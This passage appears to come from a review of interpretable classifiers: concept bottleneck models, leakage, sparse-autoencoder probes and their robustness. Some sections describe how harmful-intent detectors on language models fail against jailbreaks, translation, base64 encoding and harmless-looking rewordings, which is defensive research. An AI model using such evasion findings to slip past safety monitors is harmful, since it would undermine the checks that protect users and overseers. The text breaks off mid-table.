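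The companion study by Tigges and colleagues, also at Goodfire, supports the use of high thresholds. Neurons had most of their effect on the model when their activations were in the top or bottom 3% of their range, and descriptions were most precise for these strong activations. Using only the descriptions, a language model could write text that made neurons fire more strongly than anything in a sample of 10 billion tokens. The descriptions therefore identify something that activates the neuron, but they could still leave out other things that activate it. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons have several unrelated meanings, which is the problem *NeuronScope* emphasises.

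Tigges and colleagues found that switching off the weakest 92% of activations in their model's expert blocks, the parts that process only the tokens sent to them, raised its loss by only 2.9%. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) qualifies this part of the argument by counting the neurons that 23 open models each needed per token to stay within the same rise in loss. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number rose from about 14,000 to 286,000 because the largest model has far more neurons.

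The count from inneratom-ai measures how many neurons are needed, not whether they are named correctly, and inneratom-ai has yet to publish a planned test of the 90% estimate. The count suggests that five well-named neurons may capture only a small part of what a large model computes about a message, though a detector doesn't have to preserve all of the model's predictions. Labels help here too, because they can reveal useful neurons that nobody would have picked from their descriptions.

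A detector for harmful text also has to work on messages written to evade it. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) objects that Goodfire's conclusions depend on which texts the researchers used, and asks for tests on jailbreaks, malicious prompts and gibberish. A description of a neuron based on ordinary text may be accurate for that kind of text but fail to predict how the neuron responds to a prompt in an invented code. Before relying on the detector, a builder can rewrite a few dozen harmful messages in disguised forms and check whether the chosen neurons still fire.

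## How much accuracy do image classifiers lose when they may use only a few concepts?

An image classifier that bases each prediction on about five concepts can come within three to seven percentage points of the accuracy of the network it is built on, if the concepts come from that network. An older method, which takes its concepts from a language model, loses 14 to 19 points under the same limit. *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations* (De Santis, Tong and colleagues, 2026) reports both results, from tests on images of birds, skin lesions and everyday objects. Earlier papers reported smaller losses, but their classifiers could use many more concepts per prediction, and some of their accuracy came from information that the concepts' names do not describe.

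### Results without a strict limit

In 2020, the concept bottleneck models of Koh and colleagues slightly outperformed a standard network on knee X-rays but were 2 to 7 percentage points less accurate on bird photographs. The X-ray task suits the method unusually well, because radiologists use the same clinical concepts to assign the severity grade that the model predicts. The bottleneck models also needed far fewer training X-rays to match the standard network's accuracy.

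In 2023, Oikarinen and colleagues tested the label-free models described earlier, which keep 25 to 35 non-zero weights per class. The table compares the models' accuracy, in per cent, with that of the original networks. The middle column gives the accuracy of classifiers that use equally few weights per class, but on the network's unnamed activations.

| Dataset | Original network | Few unnamed activations | Label-free concepts |
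|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR10 (10 kinds of object) | 88.8 | 83.0 | 86.4 |
| CIFAR100 (100 kinds of object) | 70.1 | 58.3 | 65.1 |
| Birds (200 species) | 76.7 | 76.0 | 74.3 |
| Places365 (365 kinds of scene) | 48.6 | 38.5 | 43.7 |
| ImageNet (1,000 kinds of object) | 76.1 | 74.4 | 72.0 |

The label-free models lost between 2.4 and 5.0 points of accuracy. On three of the five datasets they did better than classifiers on unnamed activations, so some of the loss comes from the limit on weights rather than from using names.

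Rao, Mahajan and colleagues (2024), in *Discover-then-Name*, reported almost no loss of accuracy with DN-CBM. They trained a sparse autoencoder on CLIP's image vectors. Because CLIP places images and words in the same space, they could name each latent after the common English word whose vector was closest to the latent's direction. On ImageNet, a classifier on these latents was 72.9% accurate, compared with 73.3% for a dense head on the same CLIP vectors. With a larger version of CLIP, the figures were 79.5% and 80.2%. They penalised large weights but chose the strength of the penalty by accuracy, and did not fix how many concepts a prediction could use.

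### How leakage raises accuracy

Suppose two species of bird always have a yellow breast, so this feature can't be used to tell them apart. The model computes its "yellow breast" score from the whole photograph, and may give one species 0.9 and the other 0.8 because their heads differ. Both scores round to 1, so the concept prediction is correct every time. But the final layer receives the unrounded scores and can separate the species perfectly with a threshold of 0.85. A person who reads the formula will think the model distinguished the species by breast colour.

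This is leakage. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) defines the kind that affects the final prediction with mutual information, the measure used earlier to select features. It occurs when

I(ĉᵢ; Y) > I(cᵢ; Y)

where ĉᵢ is the predicted score for concept i, cᵢ is the true concept and Y is the class. In the example, if the two species are equally common, the score carries 1 bit about the species and the true concept carries none. A score can also leak information about other concepts. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) gives the example of a model that predicts whether a person is male. Its score for "young" encodes the name of a basketball team, which helps with the prediction but has nothing to do with age.

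As explained earlier, joint training and a large number of linear concepts both encourage leakage. The bird dataset's labels are a less obvious cause. A single online worker labeled each photograph, and the results were noisy, so Koh and colleagues replaced them with the majority vote within each species. If most crows in the data have black wings, every photograph of a crow gets the label "black wings", even one that shows only the head.

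All photographs of a species therefore have the same list of 112 labels, and no two species share a list. A model can get every concept right by recognising the species and reproducing its list, and the final layer can then identify the species from the list. Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026) found in *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* that the majority labels agree with the labels for individual photographs only about 82% of the time. A model that relied on what is visible would match the majority labels about that often. The models of Koh and colleagues matched them about 97% of the time, so they must have inferred many concepts from the species.

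### How much of the accuracy is leakage?

Saralajew and colleagues trained classifiers on the true concepts, which contain no leakage, using the labels for individual bird photographs. The best of three methods identified 37.5% of the species, while the bottleneck models of Koh and colleagues identified between 76% and 80%. A bottleneck model could legitimately exceed 37.5%, because the labels contain errors and a yes-or-no label omits shades of colour that the model can see. But these limitations of the labels are unlikely to explain a gap of about 40 points.

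Saralajew and colleagues then looked for the source of the extra information. They trained models to predict the concepts, froze those models, and measured how accurately a linear classifier could identify the species from the concept scores. Accuracy was 72% when each score could depend on the whole image, but 43% when it could depend only on a patch of 33 by 33 pixels. Most of the extra information therefore seems to come from outside the feature that the concept describes, although the two models used different networks and may differ in other ways. Adding joint training to the patch model raised species accuracy to 55% but lowered concept accuracy from 90% to 71%.

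Rounding the concept scores to 0 or 1 is a common remedy for leakage. It removes fine differences, such as between 0.8 and 0.9, but it can't remove information already in the list of labels. For an ordinary bottleneck model trained on the majority labels, rounding reduced the accuracy recoverable from the scores only from 69.0% to 68.5%.

Rounding has a much larger effect when the true concepts cannot identify the class. *CBM-Bench* (Alshami, Agnihotri and colleagues, 2026) compared models with rounded and continuous concepts on three datasets, two of which label the visible parts of objects. The table shows the range of accuracies, in per cent, for three models of each type.

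| Dataset | Rounded concepts | Continuous concepts | Standard network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | 72–73 | 70–74 | 73 |
| Pascal-Part | 52–70 | 80–83 | 89 |
| PartImageNet | 9–10 | 71–75 | 77 |

PartImageNet has 158 classes but only 40 part labels, and many classes share the same parts. A classifier given the true part labels was about 12% accurate, while the models with continuous scores were about 60 points more accurate. All six models predicted the parts with at least 98% accuracy. On their own, accuracies of 98% for the concepts and 75% for the classes would misleadingly suggest that the bottleneck worked almost perfectly.

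Alshami and colleagues also measured leakage concept by concept:

CTLᵢ = max( 0, [ I(ĉᵢ; Y) − I(cᵢ; Y) ] / H(Y) )

H(Y) is the total uncertainty about the class, so a score of 1 means that a concept fully determines the class when it should give no information about it. Models with rounded concepts had almost no leakage by this measure. Models with continuous concepts had more, especially on the two datasets of parts. Because the measure averages over single concepts, it may understate leakage that is spread in small amounts across all 40.

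Saralajew and colleagues accept that a model with an incomplete list of concepts may need some leakage to be accurate. But a user can't then treat the listed concepts as the full reason for a prediction. This is less of a concern for the knee X-ray result than for the bird result, because radiologists labelled each X-ray separately. However, the X-ray models also used continuous scores.

### Random words as concepts

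Replacing the concepts with irrelevant ones is another way to test whether they matter. In *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models*, models that used random strings of letters or terms from Roman law as concepts still classified photographs from 100 ImageNet classes with more than 85% accuracy. Both layers of these models were linear, so together they amounted to a dense head. Adding a non-linear layer to the concept model reduced accuracy with irrelevant concepts by about 25 percentage points.

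*Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) proposes a similar test that keeps the real names. The test shuffles the concept labels among the training images, so that a photograph of a lorry may get the labels of a frog, and then retrains the model. If predictions depend on what the concepts mean, accuracy should fall to chance, which is 10% on CIFAR10 and 1% on CIFAR100. The label-free method stayed well above chance because its final layer could recover the class from the continuous scores.

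### Limiting the number of concepts

Srivastava and colleagues proposed comparing models only when they use equally few concepts. Random concepts can imitate a dense head if there are enough of them, but five random concepts per class usually cannot. Their measure is the number of effective concepts (NEC), the average number of non-zero weights per class:

NEC = (1/C) Σᵣ Σₖ 1[ Wₖᵣ ≠ 0 ]

Here C is the number of classes, Wₖᵣ is the weight of concept k for class r, and 1[ ] equals 1 when the condition inside holds and 0 otherwise. To reach a chosen NEC, the builder starts with a penalty on the final layer strong enough to give the sparsest weights, weakens the penalty step by step until the NEC is close to the target, and then deletes the smallest weights to match the target exactly.

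The table shows accuracy in per cent at an NEC of 5. Srivastava and colleagues introduced VLG-CBM, which uses an object detector to check whether a concept is visible in an image.

| Dataset and network | Random concepts | Label-free | VLG-CBM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birds, network trained on birds | 68.9 | 53.5 | 75.8 |
| Birds, CLIP | 25.4 | 31.4 | 60.4 |
| ImageNet, network trained on ImageNet | 41.5 | 60.3 | 73.2 |
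| ImageNet, CLIP | 18.0 | 52.9 | 59.7 |

The limit lowered the label-free method's accuracy by about 21 points on birds and 12 on ImageNet, compared with its results at 25 to 35 weights per class. Random concepts sometimes worked even under the limit. In the first row, they beat the label-free method by 15 points, probably because that network had already learned to separate these 200 species, so almost any direction in its activations separates some of them.

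When a classifier is trained with many concepts to avoid this loss, a list of its five most important concepts can leave out others that change the prediction. Srivastava and colleagues tested this on the bird data by keeping only the five largest weights for each class. The label-free model changed its prediction for 49% of the photographs.

### From weights to contributions

De Santis and colleagues object that NEC restricts the vocabulary too much when there are few classes. With three classes, an NEC of 5 allows at most 15 concepts in the whole model. Yet one class can look very different from image to image, and may need many concepts overall even if each image needs only a few. They therefore count the concepts that matter for each prediction. The contribution of concept k to class r on image i is

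uₖᵣ(i) = | gₖ(i) × Wₖᵣ |

where gₖ(i) is the concept's score before conversion to a probability, rescaled to have a mean of zero. Let n(i, r) be the smallest number of concepts whose contributions add up to at least a share τ of the total. The number of contributing concepts (NCC) is the average of n over all N images and C classes:

NCC = (1/NC) Σᵢ Σᵣ n(i, r)

De Santis and colleagues set τ to 0.95. The following example, with invented numbers, applies the formula to the class "pineapple" and two photographs, one of a plant in a field and one of peeled fruit.

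| Concept | Weight | Score, field | Contribution, field | Score, peeled | Contribution, peeled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crown of spiky leaves | 1.0 | 3.0 | 3.00 | −0.1 | 0.10 |
| Patterned rind | 1.0 | 2.5 | 2.50 | −0.1 | 0.10 |
| Rows of plants | 0.5 | 4.0 | 2.00 | −0.1 | 0.05 |
| Slices of yellow flesh | 1.5 | −0.1 | 0.15 | 5.0 | 7.50 |
| Total | | | 7.65 | | 7.75 |

For the field photograph, 95% of the total is 7.27. The two largest contributions add up to 5.5 and the three largest to 7.5, so n is 3. For the peeled fruit, 95% of the total is 7.36 and the largest contribution alone is 7.5, so n is 1. The average n for this class is 2, although its four non-zero weights count as 4 towards the NEC. If τ is 1, every non-zero contribution counts and NCC equals NEC.

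A low NCC makes single predictions easy to explain, but the whole classifier can still use many concepts. The ImageNet model that De Santis and colleagues built has an NCC of 5 but uses 2,572 concepts in total. NCC is also an average, so some predictions need more concepts than that.

### Why a low concept count is not enough

Limiting the number of concepts cannot prevent leakage if a single concept identifies the class. De Santis and colleagues found this problem in VLG-CBM. The method uses a language model to list concepts for each class, and an object detector searches each training image only for the concepts on its own class's list. If "red shoulders" is on the list for only one species, it is never marked as present in training photographs of other species. Learning to detect "red shoulders" is then almost the same as learning to recognise that species.

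To demonstrate this, De Santis and colleagues replaced every concept for the bird dataset with "bird" and a random dictionary word, such as "bird pizza". They changed nothing else, so each species kept its assigned concepts under their new names. The classifier was nearly as accurate as the original network at an NCC of about 1.5, so one or two meaningless phrases were enough to explain a typical prediction. The high scores for VLG-CBM in the previous table are therefore poor evidence that its concepts are useful.

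Having the detector search every image for every concept stopped the leak. Accuracy then fell considerably with both real and random concepts, but rose again as the classifier used more of them. Real concepts gave slightly higher accuracy than random ones when the NCC was low.

### Taking the concepts from the network

De Santis and colleagues suspected that models also lose accuracy because people and language models choose concepts that the network cannot detect or that do not help with the task. Their alternative, the mechanistic concept bottleneck model (M-CBM), starts from what the network has already learned. They build it in four steps:

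1. They train a sparse autoencoder on the network's activations and discard latents that are almost never active, provided that this barely affects how well the reconstructed activations support the original classifier.
2. They show OpenAI's GPT-4.1 ten images that strongly activate a latent, with the relevant regions highlighted, and ten that do not activate it. Half of the latter closely resemble the activating images. GPT-4.1 writes a short description, which must not be the name of a class, and the researchers merge descriptions that are nearly identical.
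3. GPT-4.1 marks each concept as present or absent in up to 1,000 images, which it sees in grids of 25. About half of them activate the latent, and the researchers spread the selection across classes so that a concept does not become a stand-in for one class.
4. They train a new layer to predict these labels from the activations, and then a sparse linear layer to predict the class from the concept scores.

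De Santis and colleagues train the new layer on labels that GPT-4.1 assigned using each latent's description. Using the latents themselves as the concepts would be simpler, but a latent's description is only a guess about what activates it, and training on the labels ties the score more closely to the name. Naming and labelling cost about $0.16 per concept. The method produced 278 concepts for birds, 73 for skin lesions and 2,648 for ImageNet.

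### Accuracy at five concepts per prediction

De Santis and colleagues compared M-CBM with three earlier methods on the bird photographs, close-up images of seven kinds of skin lesion, and ImageNet. Each cell of the table shows the accuracy in per cent at an NCC of 5, followed by the average accuracy over NCCs of 5, 10, 15, 20, 25 and 30.

| Method | Birds | Skin lesions | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
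| Original network, no limit | 76.7 | 79.4 | 76.2 |
| M-CBM | 73.7 / 74.2 | 72.8 / 75.5 | 72.2 / 73.6 |
| VLG-CBM with the leak closed | 69.1 / 72.3 | 64.6 / 72.6 | not tested |
| Label-free | 58.1 / 71.1 | 61.4 / 67.6 | 62.2 / 69.1 |
| DN-CBM, larger CLIP network | 48.1 / 66.2 | 43.9 / 56.1 | 60.2 / 70.0 |
| DN-CBM, smaller CLIP network | 38.2 / 49.0 | 35.4 / 54.6 | 46.7 / 57.2 |

At an NCC of 5, M-CBM lost 3.0 points of accuracy on birds, 6.6 on skin lesions and 4.0 on ImageNet. Balanced accuracy is a fairer measure for skin lesions because some are much rarer than others, and by that measure the loss was 5.2 points (70.1% against 75.4%). De Santis and colleagues did not test the corrected VLG-CBM on ImageNet because searching every image for every concept would have taken about 300 days on one graphics processor.

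DN-CBM is the clearest example of how much accuracy can depend on the number of concepts. With the larger CLIP network, its ImageNet accuracy was within a point of the dense head's when Rao and colleagues set no fixed limit on concepts, but about 20 points below it at an NCC of 5. Its accuracy on birds and skin lesions is also lower because it has to use CLIP, while the other methods used networks trained on those images.

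NCC was a looser limit than NEC, especially with few classes. At an NEC of 5, M-CBM's accuracy was 72.5% on birds, 69.4% on skin lesions and 71.2% on ImageNet. Accuracy dropped most on skin lesions, where the number of concepts in use fell from 47 to 29.

M-CBM correctly identified a great grey shrike in a photograph, with the largest contributions coming from the concepts "black mask across eyes" (4.64), "gray body with white underparts" (1.75) and "white wingbars on gray wings" (1.60). Together with a fourth concept, "dark cap with pale cheek", these make up more than 95% of the total. For the same photograph, DN-CBM chose the wrong species based on the concepts "colors", "kramer", "field", "beige" and "flea".

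M-CBM also seems to learn its concepts more reliably. On held-out bird photographs, its concept scores had an average AUC of 0.90, compared with 0.62 for the corrected VLG-CBM. However, De Santis and colleagues tested each method against labels from its own labelling system, so the AUCs measure how consistent and learnable the concepts are, not whether the labels are right. GPT-4.1's labels for the bird photographs agreed with human labels 69% of the time. Showing it one image at a time raised agreement to 74%, but would have increased the labelling cost for ImageNet from $370 to $9,250. The human labels are noisy too, so GPT-4.1's true accuracy may be higher.

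The results depend heavily on the model that names and labels the concepts. Replacing GPT-4.1 with the open-weight model InternVL3.5 lowered accuracy at an NCC of 5 by 2.3 points on birds, 5.4 on skin lesions and 15.4 on ImageNet. InternVL3.5 wrote vaguer descriptions, so more of them were near-duplicates, and merging left only 1,768 concepts for ImageNet. GPT-4.1 dates from 2025, and De Santis and colleagues expect stronger models to improve the results.

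### What M-CBM does not solve

De Santis and colleagues state that limiting the NCC reduces leakage but does not eliminate it. They repeated the random-word test with M-CBM on the bird photographs. Real concepts did clearly better than random words at an NCC of 3 to 5, but from about 10 upwards random words did almost as well. The averages in the table are therefore weak evidence about the concepts, because they mostly come from NCCs of 10 or more. The figures at an NCC of 5 are better evidence, but some of that accuracy probably comes from leakage too, because random words did much better than chance even at low NCCs.

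The other main limitation, which all concept bottleneck models share, is that people can read the final layer but not the neural network that scores the concepts. The score for "black mask across eyes" may depend on the mask or on something else that shrikes have in common, and De Santis and colleagues know of no systematic way to tell which. M-CBM is also harder to set up than competing methods, because the autoencoder needs different settings for each dataset and somebody has to check that its latents make sense.

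The accuracy lost by relying only on what the concepts mean could therefore be larger than three to seven points. The 37.5% for birds and 12% for PartImageNet show how large the loss can be with a fixed list of human labels. M-CBM's concepts were chosen to suit the network and the task, so the loss is probably smaller for them, but nobody can repeat the calculation without true labels for those concepts.

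### Other comparisons at a fixed size

Some recent papers compare methods that use similar numbers of concepts, but the numbers are much higher. *Flexible Concept Bottleneck Model* (2025) compares methods with a number of effective concepts (NEC) between about 25 and 34 on five datasets. This is fairer than ignoring the number of concepts, but random concepts can perform well at that size, so higher accuracy need not mean better concepts.

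*Hyperbolic Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) uses a stricter limit and also finds that the choice of method matters most when concepts are few. Its method scores each concept by whether the image entails it, in a curved space where general ideas contain more specific ones. With ten active concepts on ImageNet, it reached 34.6% accuracy, more than twice that of the label-free method on the same network. On CIFAR100 with no limit on concepts, it led by only 2.7 points (72.2% against 69.5%). Its ImageNet accuracy is far below M-CBM's, but the two are not directly comparable because the underlying networks differ.

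A stronger network can also narrow the gap. In *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models*, the best concept model on 100 ImageNet classes was 1.2 points behind a dense head when both used an older network, ResNet-50 (90.1% against 91.3%). With Meta's newer Perception Encoder, it was 0.4 points behind (96.1% against 96.6%). The number of concepts per prediction was not held fixed, so these gaps are comparable with the label-free results of 2023 but not with the losses at an NCC of 5.

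## Which kind holds up better when the inputs change?

Feature classifiers usually hold up no better than dense heads when the inputs change, and often hold up worse. Many researchers expected the opposite, because a classifier that uses a few meaningful features is less able to learn accidental patterns in its training data. Feature classifiers do hold up better in a minority of results, mainly on translated or messy text.

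In most of these tests, the label keeps its meaning and only the inputs change, which researchers call covariate shift. For example, a complaint written in French is still a complaint, but a classifier trained on English messages may misclassify it.

### Why named features might transfer better

In a 2025 post about their own negative results, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on Google DeepMind's interpretability team argue that a classifier can learn noise and spurious correlations from its training data as well as the true signal. With enough data, it learns to ignore the noise. Spurious correlations are harder to remove because they hold throughout the training data and fail only once the classifier is in use.

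Suppose a company trains a classifier to detect complaints, and most of the complaints in its training data came through a web form that adds a reference number, while other messages came by email. A head trained on dense representations can learn to treat traces of the reference number as evidence of a complaint. A classifier limited to the features "mentions a charge or refund", "reports that something does not work" and "thanks the staff" should lose less accuracy when customers start complaining by chat, because none of its features records the reference number.

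This only works if the selected features are not themselves accidentally correlated with the label and each one still detects its property on the new inputs, and either condition can fail. The feature classifier that Bricken and colleagues trained to detect prompts about biological weapons treated requests for academic formatting as a sign of harmlessness, because the two occurred together in the synthetic training prompts.

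### When the language changes

The best-known result in favour of features comes from the same study. Bricken and colleagues translated one of their synthetic test sets into languages such as Korean and Hebrew, and into encodings such as base64, which turns text into a string of letters, digits and symbols. The feature classifier had an AUC of 0.96 on these prompts, against 0.90 for the dense head, a larger gap than on the untranslated prompts. In one example, a biology student asks about the long-term complications of pneumonia. The dense head's classification changed when the student wrote in text-message shorthand, while the feature classifier classified both versions as harmless.

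This is one test set on one subject, and the dictionary suited it unusually well because biology made up 90% of the dictionary's training mix.

*Sparse Autoencoder Features for Classifications and Transferability* tested toxicity detection across languages. Classifiers trained on English had F1 scores 15–20% lower on Spanish, Russian and German than classifiers trained on the target language. Translating the text into English first did not beat training on the original. So the latents carry some of the meaning of "toxic" from one language to another, but lose much of it.

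It is less clear that the latents carry more than a dense vector does. The full set of binarised latents reached the highest F1 scores, but its results varied widely, partly because it transferred poorly from German to Chinese. The dense head's best score was lower, but its results varied less. Classifiers on 10, 20 or 50 latents chosen by mean difference had a higher average than the full set and varied less, though their best scores were lower. This gives the hypothesis some support, since the smaller sets were more dependable.

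Tillman and Mossing trained detectors for harassment and violence on English passages and tested them on other languages. They also tested transfer between single prompts and multi-turn conversations, which made four cases. To separate robustness from general quality, they trained each kind of classifier on different amounts of data and compared classifiers that did equally well on familiar inputs. In two of the four cases, max-pooled latents did worse on the new inputs than a plain dense head on the last token. The dense head with an added question matched or beat the plain one in all four. The latents did worst when the language changed, while all the methods performed more alike when the chat format changed.

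A classifier whose accuracy drops more when the inputs change can still be the better choice. If a classifier built on pooled latents is more accurate on familiar inputs, its accuracy can drop further than the other classifier's and still end up equal to it.

Both studies changed the language of the inputs but got opposite results. One possible reason is that Bricken and colleagues translated existing prompts, which kept the content the same, while Tillman and Mossing's non-English passages were probably separate texts that also differed in subject and style. Another possible reason is that Tillman and Mossing's autoencoder had no extra training on text related to the task.

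### The "living room" latent

Kantamneni and colleagues tested more kinds of shift than anyone else in this group. They trained classifiers on the original data, then tested them on 300 altered examples for each of eight tasks. They changed the language for three tasks. For another three, they altered the spelling or form of people's names, or replaced historical figures with cartoon characters. The last two used existing "extreme" versions of tests of grammar and logical entailment. They couldn't use validation data from the original distribution to tell which method would do best after a shift, so they compared a single SAE classifier with a dense head, logistic regression on the activations. The dense head generally did better. In *Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing*, Kantamneni and Engels called their results "substantially more negative" than those in their earlier post.

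They then investigated two possible reasons. The SAE classifiers might have relied on latents that were only accidentally connected to the task, or the latents might have been relevant but stopped working on the new inputs.

Kantamneni and colleagues tested the first explanation, that spurious latents were the problem, on three tasks. They used o1's rankings of eight latents, described earlier, in which o1 had been told to mark down any that looked spurious given the coming shift. If the explanation were right, a classifier using only the top-ranked latents should transfer better. Cutting eight latents to one raised the AUC on shifted data by 0.024 for spotting the phrase "living room" and by 0.052 for the entailment task. On the third task, recognising politicians, they concluded that the classifier needed all eight latents, but they also reported a change of 0.077 and called it an increase,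 which fits badly with that conclusion. The gains were much smaller than the losses caused by the shift, so spurious latents can't be the main explanation.

In the "living room" task, one latent, described as responding to mentions of living rooms, identified English sentences containing the phrase with an AUC of 0.99. When the researchers translated the test sentences into French, its AUC fell to 0.64. They then had GPT-4o translate "living room" into 15 languages. The latent was more active on the English phrase than on any translation, and it did not respond to the French one at all.

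A latent that fired on only 28% of the sentences with the phrase and on none of the others would also have an AUC of 0.64.

This latent was plainly relevant, and anyone reviewing the classifier would have kept it. Its description was accurate for English text but left out that the latent works only in English. A reader cannot discover that from English examples alone.

Each such failure matters more when a classifier has fewer features. The three-feature complaint classifier from the start of this report gave "You charged me twice and the app still crashes" a probability of 0.92. If a customer sends the same message in Spanish and the latent for "does not work" does not activate, the score drops from 2.4 to 0.2 and the probability drops to 0.55. If the latent for charges and refunds also fails to activate, only the intercept is left and the probability is 0.17. A dense head can spread its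 weight over many weak signals, some of which may still be present after translation. Under the hypothesis, this breadth is a weakness because it also lets in accidental patterns.

### New jailbreaks

Smith and colleagues at DeepMind tested the hypothesis on a task that matters for safety, recognising prompts written with harmful intent. They trained classifiers on 4,046 prompts, using activations from the chat version of Gemma 2 9B. The harmful prompts came from HarmBench, a collection of dangerous requests, and the harmless ones from Alpaca, a collection of ordinary instructions. Some harmful prompts included a jailbreak, and the team labelled these "harmful" whether or not the jailbreak worked. The team also made difficult harmless prompts by taking a dangerous text and asking only a harmless question about it, such as how many words it contained.

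The shifted test set had 3,850 prompts from other collections, with jailbreaks and harmless rewordings that were not in the training data. One of the new rewordings was a request to repeat the text in capitals. Where the team had jailbreaks of different strengths, it put the weaker ones in the training set to make the test harder.

Dense heads were nearly perfect on both familiar and shifted prompts. The best single latent could not fit the training data. Classifiers with about 20 latents fitted it well and did well on new prompts of the same kind, but Smith and colleagues found them distinctly worse on the shifted set. This is the reverse of the prediction that classifiers with fewer inputs would transfer better.

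Smith and colleagues suspected that the autoencoder was at fault because it had not been trained on real chat responses. Further training on chat data closed only about half the gap. They also trained a dense head on the autoencoder's reconstruction of the activations, and it did significantly worse on shifted prompts than a head trained on the original activations. That head could use every latent at once, so the limit on the number of latents does not explain why it did worse. The autoencoder must have discarded information that helps to recognise harmful intent in an unfamiliar form.

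While inspecting latents, Smith and colleagues noticed formatting differences between the two sources of training prompts and removed them. Without this change, the dense head would probably have learned the differences and transferred less well. They think they could have found the differences by other means, given more time.

The team gave basic research on autoencoders a lower priority because of several disappointing projects inside and outside DeepMind. It did not consider this project alone enough to justify the decision.

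### From synthetic data to real users

Companies often train on synthetic examples because real ones are private, so the shift from synthetic to real text is one of the most common. Bricken and colleagues tested this kind of shift with prompts written by people, and the dense head built on Claude 3 Sonnet did slightly better than the feature-based classifier.

A commercial project had the opposite result. Goodfire built detectors for personal information in messages to an AI agent run by Rakuten, a Japanese internet company. The detectors had to miss very little, and they had to be trained on synthetic messages to avoid using customers' personal data. Goodfire compared standard dense heads, heads with attention pooling and SAE classifiers. According to Goodfire, the SAE classifiers did best when applied to real messages, and also on non-English and noisy text.

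This win over attention pooling is stronger evidence than a win over a last-token head would be, because attention pooling is a strong baseline. But Goodfire sells interpretability work, so it has an interest in the outcome. The task also suits latents, since a single phrase, such as a phone number or an address, can determine the answer.

### Rewording the same request

Inputs can also change in smaller ways, such as when people add irrelevant sentences, paste a request into a template or change the punctuation. Mei and Ma measured how such changes affect latents in 27 autoencoders for eight language models. In every autoencoder, added context and new formatting changed the latents more than small edits did.

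They then applied the same changes to prompts for the two detectors mentioned earlier, which have 415 and 862 non-zero weights. The AUC stayed above 0.90 under every kind of change, but between 4.2% and 9.5% of the decisions changed. This can happen because AUC does not depend on the threshold. If a new template lowers every score by 1.0, the AUC stays the same, but the classifier now lets through a harmful prompt that had scored 0.8 above the threshold.

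A few latents caused many of the errors that the rewording produced. Resetting about 20 latents to their original values, only in the classifier's formula, reversed about 72% of those errors. The main experiments included only SAE classifiers, so they don't show whether a dense head would have been steadier.

*Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity* (2026) describes one way a harmless paraphrase can switch a latent off. Some autoencoders keep only a fixed number of the most active latents and set the rest to zero. In one example, a latent ranked 128th on a sentence about somebody's "favorite color", just high enough to be kept. When the sentence said "most cherished color" instead, the latent fell to 205th and was set to zero. A classifier on binarised features would record the property as absent. Tillman and Mossing built their classifiers with a fixed activation threshold instead of a ranking,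 so that whether a latent counted as active would not depend on the other latents.

### Do these tests measure the quality of the features?

Marks, a researcher at Anthropic, argued in the discussion of the DeepMind post that poor transfer is not good evidence against autoencoders. Even if an autoencoder split the activations perfectly into understandable latents, classifiers on a few of them might not transfer much better than dense heads. In his view, the experiments test whether a classifier generalises better when it depends on a small number of sensible concepts. If it does not, that counts against this use of interpretability in general, and better latents would not have helped.

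Neel Nanda, who leads the DeepMind team, replied to Marks that he was pessimistic for several reasons, including other failed applications and known flaws such as feature absorption, but he thought the transfer results did count. He would have been content if the latents had done nearly as well as the dense head. A large gap suggested to him that the autoencoder had not learned the right concepts, either because the autoencoder was poor or because the model has no single concept of harmful intent.

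The evidence partly supports both views. The loss from using the reconstruction supports Nanda, because it shows that the autoencoder discarded useful information. The "living room" latent fits Marks's view better, because it may accurately represent something the model computes for English text and still be a bad basis for a classifier that has to work in French.

Marks considers it a fairer test to let a person decide which latents to keep. He and his colleagues had done this in a method called SHIFT, removing gender-related latents from a classifier trained on data in which gender was correlated with the intended label. Unlike a dense head, SHIFT can do this without labelled examples that separate gender from the label. *SHIFT relies on token-level features to de-bias Bias in Bios* objects that the task was too easy, because latents that detect particular words would have been enough.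 Marks conceded that this lowered his confidence that SHIFT would work on harder cases, though he stood by the reasoning. The pruning experiment of Kantamneni and colleagues was a similar test, with o1 in place of the person, and brought only small gains.

Researchers can test whether perfect features would transfer better by using artificial data, where they know the true features. Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026) did this in *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, using new combinations of familiar concepts. In the complaints example, angry customers in the training data might always mention a refund, so a classifier could track refunds instead of anger. In the test data, the angry customers would write about deliveries.

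Dense heads often failed on the new combinations, and SAE latents did not consistently do better. But when Barin-Pacela and colleagues supplied the true dictionary and worked out the active concepts separately for each input, accuracy was about 97%, even with 10,000 concepts. An older method that learns its dictionary from the data reached 92% with up to 500 concepts, against 83% for the dense head, but fell behind when there were many more. Applying the same input-by-input calculation to the SAE's dictionary did not help, so they blame the dictionary, whose directions were badly wrong. Korznikov and colleagues found something similar in their own artificial data, where three of the four types of autoencoder they tested recovered only 7–9% of the true features while accounting for about 71% of the variance.

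Good features can improve transfer, at least when the label depends on a single concept, as it did by design in Barin-Pacela and colleagues' experiment. Harmful intent may depend on more than one. The researchers could not repeat the test on real language because no public text dataset holds out known combinations of concepts. On ordinary classification tasks with Gemma 2 2B, where the inputs did not shift, the older method was 95.8% accurate, the dense head 95.6% and the SAE 94.6%.

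## Are the probabilities of each kind calibrated?

Neither kind of classifier is guaranteed to be calibrated. Dense heads on language models range from almost perfectly calibrated to badly miscalibrated, and recent studies of concept bottleneck models mostly examine the scores of individual concepts. Both kinds are easy to recalibrate, but doing so requires labelled data that resembles the inputs the classifier will receive in use.

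### Measuring calibration

Suppose a classifier scores 100 messages, of which 30 are complaints, and only ever gives four different scores (invented numbers).

| Score | Messages | Complaints | Observed share | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 40 | 2 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 0.3 | 20 | 4 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| 0.7 | 20 | 10 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| 0.9 | 20 | 14 | 0.70 | 0.20 |

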